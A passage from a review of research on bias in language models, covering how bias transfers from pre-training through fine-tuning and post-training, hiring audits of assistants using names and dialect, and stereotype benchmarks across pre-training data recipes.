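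A simple model shows why. Suppose that a classifier multiplies each feature x of an image by a weight w, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability with the logistic function σ. In each step of training on an example with the correct answer y, the weights change by a multiple of

(σ(w · x) − y) x

If a feature is absent, its x is zero and its weight does not change, so a fine-tuning set that never contains the feature leaves its weight at the pre-trained value. In large networks, changes to shared weights can still affect how the network processes features missing from the fine-tuning data, but the same tendency appears in the experiments.

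Salman and colleagues also found that biases involving natural features can carry over from pre-training. They pre-trained a model on faces in which the men were mostly old and the women mostly young, then fine-tuned it to judge age using only pictures of women, half old and half young. The model still called men old more often than it should have. In another test, they took a model pre-trained on ordinary ImageNet, which associated yellow circles with tennis balls, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with no tennis ball category. The fine-tuned model reacted to yellow circles, but a model trained on CIFAR-10 alone did not. This comparison rules out the fine-tuning data as the source of the bias, so it gives stronger evidence than a correlation.

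Better fine-tuning data removed some of these biases. The researchers put the yellow square on fine-tuning images of every category at random, so that it was no longer correlated with any category. The model lost its bias when all its weights could change during fine-tuning, but kept part of it when only the last layer could change.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) found evidence in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* that debiasing can carry over to later text tasks. They debiased RoBERTa while fine-tuning it on one task, rather than debiasing its pre-trained weights directly, by adding a penalty for relying on words such as "Muslim" or "black". They then fine-tuned the resulting model on a second dataset without the penalty. Two of their datasets contain hate speech, one from the social network Gab and the other from the white supremacist forum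 Stormfront. The table shows the total distance between the false-positive rates for 25 groups and the overall rate, so lower is better.

| How the final classifier was made | Final task: Gab | Final task: Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the final task only | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| First the other dataset, without a penalty | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| First the other dataset, with the penalty | 12.2 | 6.9 |
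| Penalty in the final task itself | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Comparing the two middle rows isolates the effect of the penalty. Most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning came simply from training on a second hate speech dataset, and the further gain from the penalty is no larger than the variation between runs. The effect was clearer when each stage used a different half of the Gab data. There, the penalty lowered the score from 17.7 to 10.0. With another debiasing method, accuracy on harmless tweets in African American English rose from 79.0% to 81.2%.

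In one test, training RoBERTa on occupation biographies before fine-tuning it to resolve pronouns increased its gender bias. The model fine-tuned only to resolve pronouns scored 8.0 points higher on sentences that fit gender stereotypes than on sentences that contradict them. Training on the biographies first raised this gap to 10.5 points, or to 9.3 with debiasing during that stage.

Jin and colleagues showed that a later stage of fine-tuning does not always erase what the model learned in an earlier one. This is compatible with the fact that SentDebias failed in the RoBERTa experiment. SentDebias removes a direction from the model's representations, and fine-tuning can easily rebuild the association. The penalty that Jin and colleagues used instead trains the model, on a task much like the final one, not to rely on certain words. It also slowed how quickly that reliance would change at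 the start of the next stage, which may be why the effect lasted.

### Cross-tuning: swapping the instruction data

Cross-tuning tests whether a bias comes from the base model or from the instruction data. It takes two base models and two sets of instruction data, and trains a separate copy of each base model on each set. Models that share instruction data should have similar biases if the bias comes from those data, while models that share a base model should have similar biases if it comes from the base model. Cross-tuning starts from base models because training a current language model from random weights on task data alone would not produce a usable assistant.

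*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* introduced the method with two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction sets, Tulu-2 and Flan. The researchers trained each combination with three random seeds and scored the resulting twelve models on 32 cognitive biases. These are systematic errors of judgement such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. In one test, a manager has to decide what percentage of equipment to allocate, and the biased version first asks whether the figure should be above 74%. The score compares answers to the biased and neutral versions on a scale from −1 to 1.

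The simplest result concerns belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure of this bias, all six OLMo models scored negative and all six T5 models scored positive, whichever instruction data they were fine-tuned on. The averages were −0.20 and −0.23 for OLMo, and 0.10 and 0.08 for T5.

For all 32 biases together, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point in space and tested how well the points group by base model or by instruction data. One of their measures is the silhouette score:

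silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a model's average distance to the other models in its group, and b is its average distance to the models in the other group. The score is averaged over the models and is 1 for perfectly separate groups and near 0 for groups that overlap completely. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. The order was the same for six models based on Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned, which scored 0.096 when grouped by base model and 0.014 when grouped by instruction data.

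The paper concludes that cognitive biases originate mainly in pre-training. The base model clearly mattered more than the instruction data, but a silhouette score of 0.1 means the groups overlap heavily. In a more detailed analysis by scenario, grouping by instruction data also did better than chance. The main experiment updated only a small set of added weights, which may have preserved more of the base model than full fine-tuning would. The fully fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models somewhat reduce this concern.

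Repeating the training with different seeds was essential. T5 trained on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 with the three seeds for in-group bias, the tendency to favour one's own group. Someone comparing single runs could have attributed this difference to the fine-tuning data.

OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and training task as well as pre-training text, so a difference that persists through cross-tuning may not come from the text. The experiment also provides little evidence about social bias. One of the 32 tests measures stereotyping, but the average scores for the four combinations ranged only from −0.06 to 0.02, and the researchers treat anything within 0.088 of zero as no bias, so there was almost no difference to attribute to either pre-training or fine-tuning. The method could be applied to name swaps or other tests of social bias if the models differ enough at the start.

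### Why the studies disagree

Upstream and downstream scores may correlate weakly because the tests often measure different stereotypes. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, for example, compared WEAT scores for subjects such as maths and art with errors about occupations. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) repeated the comparison with 45 sets of embeddings and took the WEAT words from the downstream test. For pronouns, the correlation rose from around zero to between 0.83 and 0.91.

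This shows that a mismatch can hide a strong relationship. But Katô and Miyao also used the matched words to decide which associations to strengthen or weaken, so the experiment changed both the intervention and the measurement. Matching the words did not help with hate speech, where the correlations stayed between −0.23 and 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hateful, so a measure based on single words misses much of what the classifier uses. Even for pronouns, embeddings with a WEAT score of zero produced a downstream gap of about 0.1 in F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1.

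Results for models that take context into account are also mixed. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examined an upstream measure that had correlated strongly with several downstream ones when both used the same dataset. The correlation vanished (r² = 0.025) when the upstream measure used a different dataset. Using the same dataset may match the stereotypes better, but it can also give the two scores a shared cause. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared 19 models and found that the two kinds of measure do not necessarily correlate, even after correction for mismatches. Katô and Miyao object that none of the 19 had been debiased, so the range of bias may have been too narrow to reveal a relationship. Mismatched measures therefore explain some of the failures but not all. They are also irrelevant to the RoBERTa versions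 with random weights, which still showed the downstream pattern without any pre-training to predict it from.

Another possibility is that bias transfers more readily when a model generates text than when it classifies text. A classifier gets a new final layer that learns only from the task data, whereas a summariser keeps using the word predictions it learned in pre-training. Steed and colleagues and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues warn that their results may not extend beyond classification. But the type of task can't be the whole explanation. The image classifiers kept their biases, and so did the toxicity classifier, even after the comments about identity groups were removed. In the summaries of political tweets described earlier, much of the bias appeared only during fine-tuning. A proper test would measure the same bias in a classifier and a text generator built from the same base model,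 which none of these studies did.

The explanation that fits the most results is that a pre-trained bias tends to survive fine-tuning when the task data contain little evidence about the association. The 400,000 biographies contain plenty of evidence about gender and occupation, so fine-tuning can teach the association or overwrite an older one. The toxicity data without identity terms contain no direct evidence about the word "gay", and the pre-trained association survives. The same is true of the face classifier whose fine-tuning data included only women. This would also explain why a pre-trained bias can be hard to find in ordinary test data but still appear when the input contains an unusual name or term.

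This explanation comes from comparing studies that differ in many other ways, so it needs a direct test. An experimenter could vary the number of fine-tuning examples that mention a group, with and without pre-training, and see when the downstream bias stops depending on the pre-trained model. They should also vary the number of weights that training can change, because it affected the results for images.

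A practical approach to testing a fine-tuned classifier is to start with the fine-tuning data, which is easier to change than the pre-training data, and to check separately the groups it rarely mentions. The pre-trained model's bias scores can suggest which other groups to check.

### Which comparison rules out which source

In this table, a source is "necessary" if the bias cannot occur without it and "sufficient" if it can produce the bias on its own. Every comparison needs several training runs and a check that the altered model still does the task well.

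| Comparison | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream and downstream scores for the same occupations or terms | They correlate | Neither source, because both texts may carry the same stereotype |
| Random starting weights, same fine-tuning data | The bias remains | Pre-training as a necessary source |
| Random starting weights, same fine-tuning data | The bias disappears | The fine-tuning data as a sufficient source |
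| Same pre-trained model, fine-tuning data without the group or feature | The bias remains | Mentions in the fine-tuning data as a necessary source |
| Same pre-trained model, fine-tuning data without the group or feature | The bias disappears | Pre-training as a sufficient source |
| Cross-tuning | The bias follows the base model | Instruction data as the main source of the difference between the models |
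| Cross-tuning | The bias follows the instruction data | The base model as the main source of that difference |
| Same model and data, new random seeds | The bias appears in nearly every run | Chance in training |
| Same model and training method, pre-training texts that differ only in the suspected passages | The bias differs by more than it does between seeds | Fine-tuning data and model design as the source of that difference |

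## Prompted assistants: what persists and what post-training reverses

Fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned in pre-training. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so associations from pre-training are more likely to affect the output. But most people prompt an assistant, and post-training has already changed that model's weights, often to make it less biased. Assistants still show familiar stereotypes when researchers ask them whom a pronoun refers to, but when asked which applicant to interview, newer ones often favour groups that human employers have disadvantaged.

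### Pronouns and occupations

Sivakumar and colleagues tested Llama 3 (with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters), Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. They used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two people by occupation and then use a pronoun. In half of the sentences, the pronoun could grammatically refer to either person, as in "The carpenter phoned the nurse because she was running late" (an invented example). In the other half, only one reading is possible, as in "The carpenter phoned the nurse and wished her luck".

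To avoid the mismatched measures described in the previous section, Sivakumar and colleagues used the same one upstream and downstream:

selection bias of an occupation = (% of sentences with a male pronoun in which the model picks it) − (% of sentences with a female pronoun in which the model picks it)

If a model picks "nurse" in 30% of the sentences with male pronouns and 70% of those with female pronouns, the score is −40 points. For the upstream score, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two occupations as continuations of the text. For the downstream score, they asked a multiple-choice question with the two occupations and "Unknown" as options, either on its own (zero-shot) or after a few solved examples (few-shot).

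In every model, the upstream and downstream scores of the 40 occupations correlated at 0.94 or higher. On a second set of questions, about other kinds of bias, the correlation was at least 0.99 for socioeconomic status, 0.98 for age, 0.79 for physical appearance and 0.69 for religion, but the lower bounds were only 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

As in the RoBERTa experiments, these correlations reflect the pattern of the biases, not their size. Llama 3 70B's average selection bias, ignoring direction, fell from 21.96% to 9.88% with a zero-shot prompt, but the correlation was still 0.94.

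Solved examples can also change the size of the bias without changing the pattern much. Llama 3 8B had an average bias of 30.64% after 100 examples that followed gender stereotypes, and 15.13% after 100 examples that contradicted them, most of them from the occupations with the largest biases. The correlations with the upstream scores were 0.97 and 0.91. In an earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) gave all four models some instructions meant to promote gender equality and others meant to encourage bias. The correlation never fell below 0.92.

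These correlations are less surprising after prompting than after fine-tuning, because both measurements use the same weights and test sentences. The occupations in WinoBias also have strong gender stereotypes, so a model that keeps only the direction of each bias will produce a fairly high correlation.

The main results also can't show what survived post-training, because they compare assistants with themselves: all four models had already gone through instruction tuning when the researchers took the upstream scores. To test what survived, Sivakumar and colleagues compared the base versions of Mistral and Falcon with the instruction-tuned ones. The occupations' scores in the base and tuned versions had correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. The average bias fell from 40.87% to 34.06% in Mistral and from 30.93% to 29.46% in Falcon. This is the best evidence in the study that stereotypes from pre-training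 persist in assistants, although it comes from only two pairs of models, neither of them recent.

The zero-shot figures for Llama 3 8B and Mistral are not safe to reuse. The two models' rows are identical in all eight columns in both versions of the paper, so at least one row is probably a copying error.

### Résumé audits and the change of direction

Unlike questions about pronouns, which test how a model reads a sentence, hiring audits test how it would treat a person. Most are based on an experiment with invented résumés in which Bertrand and Mullainathan found a 50% advantage in callbacks for White names. That was a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, because few applicants of either group heard back. In 2022, the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters reported a gap of 1.6 points in about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies, after adjusting for employer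 and occupation.

Gao and colleagues applied this design to language models, using 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and four pairs of applicants for each. As the first section described, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White-sounding names and no later model did. The table adds the gender gaps and the share of yes answers for eight of the fourteen models.

| Model | Released | Answered yes | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) | Discordant race pairs |
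|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | none detected | 5.80 for women | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women | 9.2% |
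| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | none detected | 0.68 for women | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | none detected | none detected | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women | 5.9% |

Gao and colleagues note that the race and gender gaps are positively correlated across models, and suggest that one change in training moved both. The correlation is about 0.3 for the thirteen models with both figures, but about −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest gender gap and no detectable race gap, while Llama-3.1-8B had the largest race gap and a fairly small gender gap. If post-training caused the change, it did not affect race and gender together in any simple way.

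The relative size of a gap also depends on the model's acceptance rate. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points exceeds the 1.6 points from the 2004 field experiment, but the model accepted 91% of applicants. A White-sounding name therefore raised the chance of a positive response by only about 2%, compared with 50% in the field experiment. The relative gap was larger for rejections, as the model turned down applicants with Black-sounding names about a quarter more often.

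This also matters for the legal tests. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the EU's AI Act classes AI systems used in recruitment as high-risk. US employment law commonly uses the four-fifths rule, under which a selection procedure becomes suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*).

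By that rule, the race gaps of GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1-8B pass, with ratios of about 98% and 93%. Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap falls just below the limit, at roughly 79%, because the model accepted so few people that 5.8 points made a large relative difference. All three ratios assume that the published yes rates are averages over both groups. A model that passes when it accepts most applicants could fail once an employer tells it to be selective.

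A model that shows no gap between groups can still make unreliable decisions. GPT-oss-120b gave the two applicants different answers in 11.7% of the race pairs, twice GPT-3.5-turbo's share, but the differences almost cancelled out.

### Was post-training the cause?

Gao and colleagues attribute the change of direction to post-training, but they tested no base models. They also tested only one model from the older generation, and the direction of its bias may depend on the task. In the study of loans and visas described earlier, GPT-3.5 favoured women and African Americans when it had to answer yes or no.

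Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested the explanation more directly in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*. They built applicant profiles from public labour-market data for 177 occupations and ran them through 29 models. Ten comparisons matched a base model with an instruction-tuned version of the same architecture, so any difference within a pair should come from post-training.

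The table shows how an applicant's chance of selection changes when the profile belongs to each group. The figures for models are approximate, calculated from the changes Wang and colleagues report for the matched pairs. The last column is their summary of field experiments.

| Applicant | Base models | After post-training | Human employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman compared with man | +3% | +13% | +4% |
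| Black compared with White | +2% | +10% | −32% |
| Disabled compared with non-disabled | −3% | −8% | −41% |

Post-training clearly increased the effect of race and gender, which supports part of what Gao and colleagues suggest, but it didn't reverse the direction of the effect in these models. The base models already slightly favoured women and Black applicants, and post-training made that preference about five times as large. If the base models had learned the employers' bias from their corpora and applied it directly to hiring decisions, we would expect them to favour White applicants.

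The base models hardly responded to the profiles. Their choices were almost unrelated to the applicants' qualifications, so they could have held strong associations without using them. A base model continues a text, and it may not treat the profile as the basis for a decision. Post-training multiplied the weight on qualifications by 3.4 to 4.5, so some of the growth in the demographic effects may reflect models starting to base their choices on the profiles.

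Post-training increased the penalty for disability to about 2.5 times its original size, but it increased the weight on qualifications by a larger factor. The penalty therefore shrank relative to the value of a year of education or experience, even though disabled applicants were worse off in absolute terms. A report that compares a base model with an assistant should give both the absolute and the relative change.

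The averages also hide a disadvantage for some applicants in the favoured groups. When a profile lacked work experience, post-training introduced an extra penalty for women, Black applicants and disabled applicants. Wang and colleagues compare this with statistical discrimination, in which an employer uses group membership to guess what an application leaves out. An audit that uses only complete résumés from well-qualified applicants would miss this penalty.

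To find out why disability fared differently, the researchers examined the post-training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in the study whose training data are fully public. Of about 110,000 safety examples, 4.6% mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The gap was larger among examples that argued for a group's equality, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. These gaps are consistent with the results, but nobody has yet changed those examples and retrained the model to see whether the penalty shrinks.

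These experiments show that post-training can produce preferences of the same kind and in the same direction as the name effects in Gao and colleagues' audit, even when there is no pro-White gap to correct. They don't prove that post-training caused those effects, because the profiles stated race, gender and disability outright, and a name is a weaker and more ambiguous signal.

### How the hiring prompt changes the result

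Most audits use short, artificial prompts. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with a prompt of this kind and a request not to discriminate, and the models showed almost no racial or gender gap. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location, and a description of its culture from a public careers page.

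GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in favour of Black applicants when given text about Meta. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 points. These figures are averages over four versions of the request not to discriminate. The gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, context and request. Gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women.

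An obvious suspect is Meta's language about hiring people from all backgrounds. When Karvonen and Marks removed every such phrase, gaps of similar size remained. Writing out some reasoning before the decision did remove the racial gap in the Meta test, but it came back when the prompt told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For that test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone.)

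A stricter standard may matter because a name can only change the decision on an applicant who is close to the cut-off. If the prompt leads the model to accept almost everyone, few applicants are that close. Karvonen and Marks didn't test this explanation separately, and it doesn't account for the effect of the company description. But a tester can easily check it by reporting the acceptance rate and including some borderline résumés.

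Comparing pairs of inputs can reveal bias that a model's written reasoning doesn't mention. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Removing names doesn't guarantee equal treatment. When the résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni group, the open models tested favoured alumni of Howard University and Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions, over alumni of Georgetown and Emory.

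The type of decision can affect which group does better. In the salary study by Keita and colleagues, described in the first section, all five models favoured the male versions of the résumés. When the researchers changed only the name, title and pronouns, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek, acting as an ordinary recruiter, still estimated salaries 1.2% to 1.5% higher for men. GPT-4o-mini showed no detectable difference.

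So the evidence doesn't support a general claim that newer assistants favour women. A model could select more women for interview and still suggest lower salaries for them. One possible reason is that the model treats a salary question as a request to predict what employers actually pay, and so draws on real pay gaps described in its training text, but treats a question about whom to interview more as a request for a fair decision. Keita and colleagues didn't ask for interview decisions, so their results can't be used to test this explanation.

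Race had a less consistent effect on salaries. For the ordinary recruiter, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups were significant with GPT-3.5, but none were with Llama. On average, the Asian versions ranked highest and the White and Native American ones lowest. This ranking is hard to interpret because when Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the applicants' groups, the models assigned only 8% of the White versions and 48% of the Native American ones to the intended group. The ranking may partly reflect how clearly a résumé signals any minority background.

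### Summaries that change the decision

In many companies, an assistant summarises job applications before anyone decides on them. Nghiem and colleagues, whose study is discussed in the section on scoring, generated nearly a million such summaries from 1,073 invented résumés. Each summary had three sentences of facts, followed by one on the applicant's suitability.

On average, the name hardly mattered. Mean summary length differed between groups by less than one token, and the difference in positive or negative tone was negligible. The factual sentences also stayed close to the résumés. The differences were mostly in the final sentence, and in a small share of cases they were large. For one chief executive's job, Llama described an applicant with an Asian woman's name as having the "ability to direct staff". When the same résumé had a Black man's name, Llama listed staff management and financial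 accountability as things the applicant had done.

As the section on scoring described, judging applicants by those final sentences alone made the results unstable but did not bias them in one direction. When Gemma was the judge, 10.2% of name pairs fell on opposite sides of the cut-off, compared with 2.9% when it scored the résumés directly.

The same résumés also tended to produce different wording when the name stayed the same, so an employer can look for problems without guessing anyone's race or gender. Nghiem and colleagues propose summarising each application twice under the same name and having a person review it if the two summaries differ greatly. Their results suggest this would flag about three quarters of the cases in which changing the name has an unusually large effect. It would not address the consistent differences that appeared when models scored the résumés directly.

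### Dialect

Developers have probably worked hardest on racial bias triggered by names and explicit labels, because those are obvious places to look for it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested for bias without mentioning race, by changing the dialect a person wrote in. They adapted the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two accents or dialects and judge the speakers.

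One of their pairs begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" in African American English and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" in standard American English. The researchers put each text into a prompt about its author and measured how strongly a model linked it with a word x, such as an adjective or an occupation:

association(x) = average over pairs of log [ p(x | African American English text) / p(x | standard English text) ]

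A positive value means the model links x more with the African American English version. The twelve models came from the GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families. The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These words also appear among the top stereotypes of African Americans in surveys of Americans from 1933 and 1951. On average, the models' adjectives were more negative than those in the surveys.

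The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In invented murder cases, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in African American English.

Changing the dialect of a text alters more of it than changing a name does, so a model might just be penalising unusual grammar. Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or non-standard writing could not explain their results. They also found that individual features, such as "finna" for something about to happen, were enough to evoke the stereotypes. These findings make it much more likely that the models were responding to the dialect itself, although they don't rule out every difference in tone between the paired texts. Some of their other tests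 compared texts with different meanings, which is more realistic but makes the results harder to interpret.

When Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans explicitly, the answers were much more positive. The difference was greatest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were trained on human feedback. In these models, every leading stereotype was positive when the prompt named the group and negative when it used only the dialect. The researchers conclude that this training hides the prejudice without removing it. A plausible reason is that people who rank answers notice an insult to a named group, but seldom see two answers that differ only because the user wrote in another dialect.

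Later work has extended the method, with mixed results. *Aligning to What?* (2025) applied it to models trained with human feedback and found that all of them were negative about African Americans even when the prompt named the group. Hidden prejudice is therefore not always paired with polite explicit answers. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the writers of tweets either one at a time or in pairs, and found more bias when the two versions appeared together. An employer who asks an assistant to choose between two cover letters may thus get a more biased result than one who asks for separate ratings.

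Both pre-training and post-training could contribute to dialect bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that African American English makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major corpora, partly because quality filters remove it disproportionately often. It also cites a study finding that reward models, which score answers during preference training, often score standard English higher. Post-training might therefore add to dialect bias as well as fail to remove it.

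Hiring audits should test dialect separately from names, because a model can favour an applicant with a Black-sounding name and still mark down a cover letter in African American English. An audit that varies only names would detect only the advantage.

### Which current models have been tested

The latest audits leave out many systems people now use. Keita and colleagues published in November 2026, but the models they tested include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. The newest OpenAI model that Gao and colleagues tested is the small GPT-5.4-mini, and they switched off its reasoning. None of these audits covers the largest closed models from the second half of 2026, so we can't assume that the gaps have either disappeared or stayed the same.

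*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four open-weight models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. The models scored each résumé from 0 to 100 under 80 Indian names, some with surnames from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects, and some with other surnames. The study found no significant effect of surname group on the scores.

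Individual scores sometimes differed widely. After Roy and colleagues removed two required qualifications from an orthopaedic surgeon's résumé, DeepSeek gave "Rahul Damor", a name from the protected group, 30 points and "Rahul Tiwari" 70, although both had received 72 for the complete version. For a senior legal job, Nemotron's scores differed in the opposite direction. Roy and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, and with 80 names per résumé a few extreme differences are likely. These examples are a reason to repeat the scoring for weaker résumés, but not evidence of bias against a caste.

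### Where an assistant's name effect comes from

The direction of a name effect is weak evidence of its source. An assistant that favours White names may have inherited that preference from the pre-training corpus or learned it from post-training data. If an assistant favours Black names, developers may have overcorrected an earlier bias, or post-training may have strengthened a preference that the base model already had. Wang and colleagues' results seem to fit this last explanation better.

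To tell these apart, a tester can give the same counterfactual pairs to the assistant and to its base model. The base model will usually need a few solved examples to follow the format, and these should contain no demographic pattern. The tester also has to check that the base model rates a well-qualified applicant above a poorly qualified one. If it doesn't, a gap near zero means only that the model isn't doing the task.

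If the base model does the task and already shows the gap, the assistant has probably inherited it. If only the assistant shows it, something after pre-training added it. The gap counts as overcorrection only if the base model favours one group and the assistant favours the other. Comparing versions saved between post-training stages can narrow the source down further.

Most companies can't do this with a closed assistant, because its developer doesn't release the base model. They can still measure the gap in their own prompts, using their own job descriptions and acceptance rate, and should do so before trying to correct it. An instruction to give Black applicants the benefit of the doubt might reduce GPT-3.5-turbo's bias, but it would probably increase the gap in a model that already favours them.

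## Choosing different pre-training text: does the bias go away?

If a model picks up stereotypes from its pre-training corpus, a developer might train the next one on different documents. Testing whether this works is expensive because it requires training several models that differ only in their text. Yahia and colleagues used models that other researchers had already trained and released. They measured stereotypes in more than 780 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Some came from 25 models with different corpora, and about half came from ten training runs that differed only in the random seed. Changing the corpus changed the stereotype scores, but mostly by amounts that a new seed could also produce.

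### The two benchmarks

Yahia and colleagues relied mainly on two benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Both contain sentences that fit a stereotype, each with a counterpart that goes against it. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model finds the stereotypical sentence more probable:

bias score = 100 × (pairs in which log P(s) / bytes(s) > log P(a) / bytes(a)) / (all pairs)

Here, s is the stereotypical sentence, a is its counterpart, and P is the probability the model gives to the whole sentence. Dividing by the length in bytes (about one per letter) keeps longer sentences from scoring lower just because of their length. A score of 50% should mean the model has no overall preference.

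CrowS-Pairs changes the group, as in "Old people can't learn new tricks" and "Young people can't learn new tricks". According to *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), the paper that introduced it, crowdworkers in the United States wrote the 1,508 pairs, and five other workers checked each one. Yahia and colleagues used a revised version with 1,677 pairs. StereoSet keeps the subject and changes what the sentence says about it, so "The chess player was" continues with either "Asian" or "Hispanic". A third, meaningless version ends in "fox", to check that the model prefers sense to nonsense. Yahia and colleagues used 2,106 StereoSet items about race, profession, gender and religion. (Their main text describes both benchmarks as keeping the group fixed, but their own example from CrowS-Pairs changes it.)

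These benchmarks measure upstream bias, because the tester compares the probabilities the model gives two sentences, rather than two decisions as in a name swap on a task. A sentence can also be more probable for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. Before any training, OLMo 2 1B, an open model with one billion parameters, scored 46% on CrowS-Pairs overall and 21% on the pairs about religion. An untrained model has no stereotypes, but it gives every token about the same probability, so it probably favors the sentence with fewer tokens for its length. By the end of pre-training, the religion score had roughly doubled to 43%, which on its own looks like a slight preference against stereotypes. So 50% is not a reliable neutral point for every category.

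The sentences are also short and have no surrounding text, so they miss biases that depend on context, as *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* points out. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a model showing no bias on either benchmark may still be biased in other ways. Yahia and colleagues tried a third benchmark, BBQ, which is closer to a task because the model answers multiple-choice questions. But the smaller models tended to pick the same answer letter whatever the question, which pushes the bias score towards zero.

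### Word associations in the corpus

The first section gave the formula for pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose a corpus of 10 million words contains "Italy" 2,000 times, "lazy" 1,000 times and "diligent" 500 times (these numbers are invented). Yahia and colleagues count two words as occurring together if they are within 40 words of each other, so each "Italy" has 80 words around it.

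| Word | Times "Italy" has it nearby | Expected by chance | Ratio | log₂ of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lazy | 64 | 80 × 2,000 × 1,000 / 10,000,000 = 16 | 4 | 2 |
| diligent | 8 | 80 × 2,000 × 500 / 10,000,000 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

The difference between the last two values, 2 − 0 = 2, is the corpus association for this sentence pair. It means that, compared with chance, "lazy" occurs near "Italy" four times as often as "diligent" does. (The formula in the study leaves out the 80 and adds 1 to each count. Leaving out the 80 raises both values by about 6.3, so it makes no difference to the result.)

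The researchers then tested whether the model tended to prefer the stereotype in the pairs with larger differences. They adjusted for sentence length and word frequency, because a model might prefer "lazy" after any country if it is the more common word. The early correlation described in the first section appeared in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, another open model, and was positive for most types of bias. In OLMo 2 it persisted through post-training. Counts of this kind can't distinguish a stereotype from its denial, since "Italians are not lazy" also puts the two words close together.

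Stereotypes in OLMo 2 1B rose most steeply during roughly the first 7% of pre-training, or 130,000 steps. The model's CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46.1% at the start to 54.9% at step 10,000, 58.1% at step 130,000 and 59.7% at the end, so about two thirds of the total rise came in the first 0.5% of pre-training. The timing shows when the model usually learns these associations, but not whether different text could change them later.

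### Twenty-five recipes

A data recipe specifies which sources go into a corpus, in what proportions and after what filtering. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models from the DataDecide collection that differed only in their recipe. Each had one billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. All 25 scored above 50% on both benchmarks, ranging from 52.00% to 59.75% on CrowS-Pairs and from 59.35% to 63.68% on StereoSet. The table shows ten of the models. Dolma, DCLM-Baseline and Falcon+CC are large English corpora that consist mostly of web pages.

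| Recipe | CrowS-Pairs (%) | StereoSet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7 | 56.17 | 60.97 |
| Dolma 1.7 without Reddit | 56.29 | 60.40 |
| 75% Dolma 1.7, 25% DCLM-Baseline | 57.66 | 61.82 |
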